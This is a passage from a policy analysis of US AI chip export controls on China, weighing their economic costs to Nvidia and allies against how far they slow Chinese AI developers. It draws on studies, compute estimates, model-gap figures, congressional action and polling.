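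The chip shortage will end at some point. In a single quarter, Nvidia raised its commitments to buy supply and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion. If demand for AI weakens before all that capacity arrives, Nvidia will want every customer it can get, and some Chinese companies may have settled on Huawei by then. The software argument applies whether or not chips are scarce, because programmers who learn Huawei's tools while demand is high will still know them when it falls.

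### What the economic studies assume

The best empirical study is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva. They used supply chain data to find American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls, then compared those suppliers with similar companies whose customers had not. In the weeks around an announcement, an affected supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the others. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. These suppliers later received less bank lending, earned lower profits and employed fewer people.

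The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. This suggests that lost sales can matter. But the study covers controls on named Chinese companies, mostly from before the AI boom, and its suppliers, unlike Nvidia, could not count on having other buyers waiting. The $130 billion is also a loss of market value, which reflects investors' expectations about profits. It does not measure lost research.

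In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modelled full decoupling, in which American chip companies lose all their sales to China. It estimated that they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and that their research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24%.

The $14 billion is 18% of the $77 billion, roughly the share of revenue that the American chip industry spends on research, so the estimate in effect assumes that companies cut research in proportion to lost sales. That may be fair for a company making ordinary chips on thin margins, but Nvidia raised its research spending in 2025 despite lost sales. Full decoupling is also far from current policy, which leaves American companies free to sell China most chips for cars, phones and appliances.

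Earlier studies have the same limits. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group estimated that a complete ban on selling chips to Chinese customers would reduce American firms' revenue by 37% and their world market share by 18 percentage points. A year later the US Chamber of Commerce and Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that research spending would fall by $12 billion if American chipmakers lost their Chinese customers. Both are reasonable estimates of what a trade war in chips would do, but neither measures the effect of the narrower controls on AI chips that began in October 2022. Measuring that effect would require comparing research spending since then at chip companies that had relied heavily on Chinese AI customers with spending at those that had relied on them less.

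### The fight over the diffusion rule

Cloud companies attacked the diffusion rule for limiting what they could build in friendly countries. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote in January 2025 that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to China. Oracle had a lot to lose, because it had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier. Nvidia's accounts suggest the 80% figure is too high. Customers based in the United States and Taiwan, neither of which faced a cap, provided 90% of its revenue in the July 2026 quarter. Taiwanese manufacturers ship many of their servers to other countries, so the share of chips that stays in uncapped countries is lower than 90%, but it is very unlikely to be only 20%.

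Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in January 2025 that Microsoft could comply with the rule's security standards. In February he asked the Trump administration to keep those standards and drop the limits on quantity. Under the rule, an American company with "universal" status could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Smith argued that customers in Poland or Switzerland would worry about whether they could get enough chips in later years, and that some countries would turn to China. American firms could therefore lose customers long before anyone reached a cap.

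The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed out a huge change days before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, called the limits arbitrary and said they would hand markets to foreign competitors.

Biden officials replied that the rule did not restrict most buyers, since it exempted close allies and small orders. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, were small enough to need no licence. A middle-tier government could also double its country's chip allocation by agreeing to align its technology controls with American ones.

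The point about small orders is true, but it does not address the cloud companies' objection, because a rule can exempt 99% of orders and still cover most of the chips. Ninety-nine orders of 100 chips total 9,900 chips, while one large data centre may need 100,000.

When the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new paperwork, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. It published no estimate of these effects. In November 2026, the same administration introduced new licence requirements for five countries, all of which had been in that second tier.

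#### What allied governments objected to

The rule put ten European Union member states in its top tier and left out the other seventeen, although the EU is a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. On the day the Biden administration announced the rule, two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, objected to the treatment of a close military ally. Swiss officials raised their country's exclusion with Washington, partly out of concern for research.

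The harm from the caps would have depended on what a country planned to build. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, one of the most powerful in Europe, has just over 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The standard allocation of about 50,000 H100s would have allowed four more machines like it in two years, which is generous for academic research. But in February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Poland could not have hosted one within its standard allocation, though an operator with special status might have built one there. These countries lost no chips to the caps, but for some months they were less certain about what they could buy.

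### Who pays for access now

Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now face new barriers to getting chips. The United States has designated Thailand and Brazil major non-NATO allies. A Thai startup can still rent computing power from an American-owned data centre in Bangkok, which is exempt from the new licence requirement, so the country may not lose much access to AI. A Thai data-centre owner loses more, because it may have to wait for chips or may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't have to wait. No figures are available yet on how long licences take or how many applications the government refuses.

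If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the cost to allies will shift from chip buyers to makers of chipmaking machines. China accounted for 36% of sales at the Dutch firm ASML in 2024, about €10 billion, and around 40% at Tokyo Electron in the year to March 2025. The bill would restrict only part of that business. Scarcity would help both companies less than it helps Nvidia because, although ASML can sell a new machine to a factory in Taiwan or Arizona instead, it can't move a maintenance contract for a machine already in Shanghai.

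No American ally is publicly known to have switched its national AI projects to Chinese chips. Nvidia says that export controls have encouraged foreign governments to ask for its competitors' products, but it doesn't name the governments. The closest case is Malaysia, a U.S. partner but not a treaty ally. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but the government backed away from the statement within a day.

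This counts only somewhat against the more dramatic warnings about the diffusion rule, because the rule had been abandoned by then. Huawei also had few chips to spare for export, and the Commerce Department had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export law. Allies have not yet had to choose between waiting a long time for Nvidia's chips and buying readily available ones from Huawei.

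## Do chip export controls slow China enough to justify their cost?

Chip export controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power than their American rivals, but most estimates put China's best models only three to eight months behind. The gap is small partly because Chinese companies still use a lot of American technology. They rent Nvidia chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and, according to American officials and AI companies, train their models on the answers of American models.

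### The case for a lead in computing power

A developer with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. Defenders of the controls argue that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself, so the United States can stay ahead by limiting who may buy the chips and the machines that make them. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

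According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Biden administration first blocked exports of chips to China, then of the software and machinery for making them, and then of the components of that machinery. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) described the goal as cutting off China's access to leading chips "without unduly constraining American businesses".

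Defenders of the controls say the American lead in AI protects industry as well as security. Models that write software can also find flaws in an enemy's networks. A country short of chips has few to export, and its cloud companies can't easily compete for customers abroad.

Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, argued in 2025 that the controls would do more to limit how widely China could use AI than to stop it from training a single good model. The Chinese developer Moonshot's experience in July 2026 fits that argument. Days after releasing Kimi K3, its strongest model at the time, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

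### Do the controls help Huawei?

Like Nvidia, sceptics argue that the controls send customers to Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter controls to faster Chinese chip production and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to build more efficient models. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investing at home mattered more. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

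Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and Nvidia supplied 55%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

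However, these figures count sales and cards, and Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

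Epoch finds that Huawei is short of parts, while the sceptics' argument that a ban on Nvidia would let it produce more assumes that it is short of customers. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Much of Huawei's recent production used foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

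Forecasts based on parts of the chip other than memory look better for China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they used all their advanced capacity to make them, but each die also needs memory to work as an AI chip. Bernstein Research projects, according to Forkast, that Chinese production capacity will exceed domestic demand by 2028. That would be hard to achieve if memory supply grows at the rate Epoch expects.

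As long as a shortage of parts limits Huawei's chip production, selling Nvidia chips to China mostly adds to China's computing power and does little to reduce Huawei's output. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

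The sceptics have a stronger case over the longer term, as Huawei gains research money and programmers. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030, but with a guaranteed home market, Huawei will have the money to keep trying to catch up. The memory shortage also results mainly from controls on memory and chipmaking machines, so it is weak evidence for banning the sale of finished chips.

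### What DeepSeek proves

Both sides cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models caused a fall in American technology shares in January 2025. DeepSeek had released its V3 model a month earlier. It said in V3's technical report that it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

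V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model it matched or beat on many tests.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3. It excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report, and it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

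Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first controls, and it was legal to sell in China until October 2023. It was almost as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but we can infer little from it about the tighter rule that replaced it.

Cheap training doesn't by itself prove that the controls failed, because efficient methods also help the labs with the most chips. If a new method makes every chip ten times as productive, a lab with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000. But a rival with 100,000 chips that copies the method can do what used to take a million, so it still has 50 times as much computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could copy them.

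The sceptics can fairly answer that a 50-fold lead gives little protection if a rival can build something dangerous with 20,000 chips' worth of computing. Controls can delay a rival's progress to a given level of capability, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach that level.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Defenders of the controls often quote this, and it is persuasive because he had no obvious reason to make American policy look good.

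It is less clear which chips DeepSeek uses now. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the company had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the controls ban from China. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April, and Tom's Hardware lists V4 as one cause of China's shift to Huawei's chips. Both accounts could be true, since a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is still unreliable.

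### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips available to Chinese companies from every source, in H100 equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
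| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's supply. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese models need, came to nearly the same number. But the smuggling figure can change a lot with a single report: news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

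On these figures, Chinese companies got about half of their computing power from smuggling and foreign rental. That is a serious failure if the aim was to deny them advanced chips. Better enforcement could therefore still make a large difference. The November 2026 rule restricts renting, the largest source. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

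Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it into 2027.

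This is the most direct evidence that controls could slow Chinese developers, though it is a forecast from anonymous sources. It also counts against ChinaTalk's view that distance makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs.

The Business Times reports that, besides its shortage of chips, Z.AI faced American labs that had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Blocking distillation slows Chinese developers without reducing Nvidia's sales. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its design lets it match models three or four times its size. Sceptics of export controls predict this kind of response to scarcity.

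### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public.

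Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that it ranked behind only two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on one widely used index, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. Kimi did much worse at hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain the difference, if Moonshot trained Kimi mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude and having access to restricted Nvidia chips.

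The newest figures are also mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model within 93 days but still trails the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

A gap of several months is roughly what we would expect from the difference in chips. If frontier training compute doubles every six months and better algorithms effectively double it every nine months, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A lab that always had a tenth of the leader's chips would then reach each level of effective compute about a year later. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about a sixth of what the rest of the world has, which implies a delay of about nine months. This calculation is crude because national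 totals don't show what any one lab has, and because distillation shortens the delay.

Even strict controls are unlikely to put China many years behind. Whether a few extra months matter depends on how the leader uses them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the more important question is how the gap would change if American labs slowed down to work on safety. On that view, a lead is valuable partly because it lets a country be careful.

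### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has consistently supported chip controls. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 model cost about as much as existing trends implied, and that controls mattered even more if the next models would need millions of chips. In April 2025 the company backed the diffusion rule and asked for tighter limits on small orders that needed no licence. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a security argument for it.

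OpenAI has become less supportive of export controls. In March 2025 it advised the White House to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers, with more countries in the top one and China still shut out. That August, Sam Altman told reporters that he doubted the controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways around them.

In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, asked Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The council wrote that the act would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Roll Call names Anthropic as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying. The letter supports the same conclusion about OpenAI's view as Altman's remarks, but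 it is weaker evidence because it comes from a trade group.

### Why Congress moved in late 2026

Congress had a similar fight in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, the bill to give American chip buyers priority. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren led the effort in the Senate, which passed the bill in its defence bill that October. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of chips, supported it.

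Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others. White House officials also lobbied against the bill, and negotiators dropped it in December, days before President Trump announced the H200 sales. The H200 rule's requirement about delays to American orders is a weaker version of what the bill proposed.

Support for controls was already broad in March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. In November, Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt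 as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) noted that no finding had established that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned.

House Speaker Mike Johnson soon spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access to chips. Warren and Banks said the Commerce Department had approved exports to companies with reported links to the Chinese military, but Nvidia has said the military does not buy its chips. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Warren said the main question was how Jensen Huang had raised profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

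The Nvidia scandal made it harder for politicians to defend the existing controls. It is evidence about enforcement, but almost no evidence about how much the controls slow Chinese AI. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

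### What Americans say they want

Pollsters have asked Americans several times to choose between caution and speed in AI, and most choose caution:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or moving fast to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
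| Pew Research Center, published April 2025 | Whether government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% worried more about not far enough, 21% about too far |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose rules, 9% speed |
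| Axios Harris, 2025 | Whether companies should take their time and get AI right, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% agreed |

The wording explains much of the difference between the results. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, mentioned terrorists and foreign adversaries on only one side of its question, which probably made caution more popular. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Pew's question mentioned no trade-off, and about a fifth of its respondents chose neither answer. The Axios Harris question was about companies and did not mention China.

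None of the four questions was about chip exports. Someone who wants American companies to slow down could support chip controls because they might stop China from catching up in the meantime. Someone who wants the fastest possible progress could support them to hold China back, or oppose them because they cost Nvidia sales. It would be better to tell people roughly how many months the controls delay China and what they cost, and then ask whether the delay is worth the cost.
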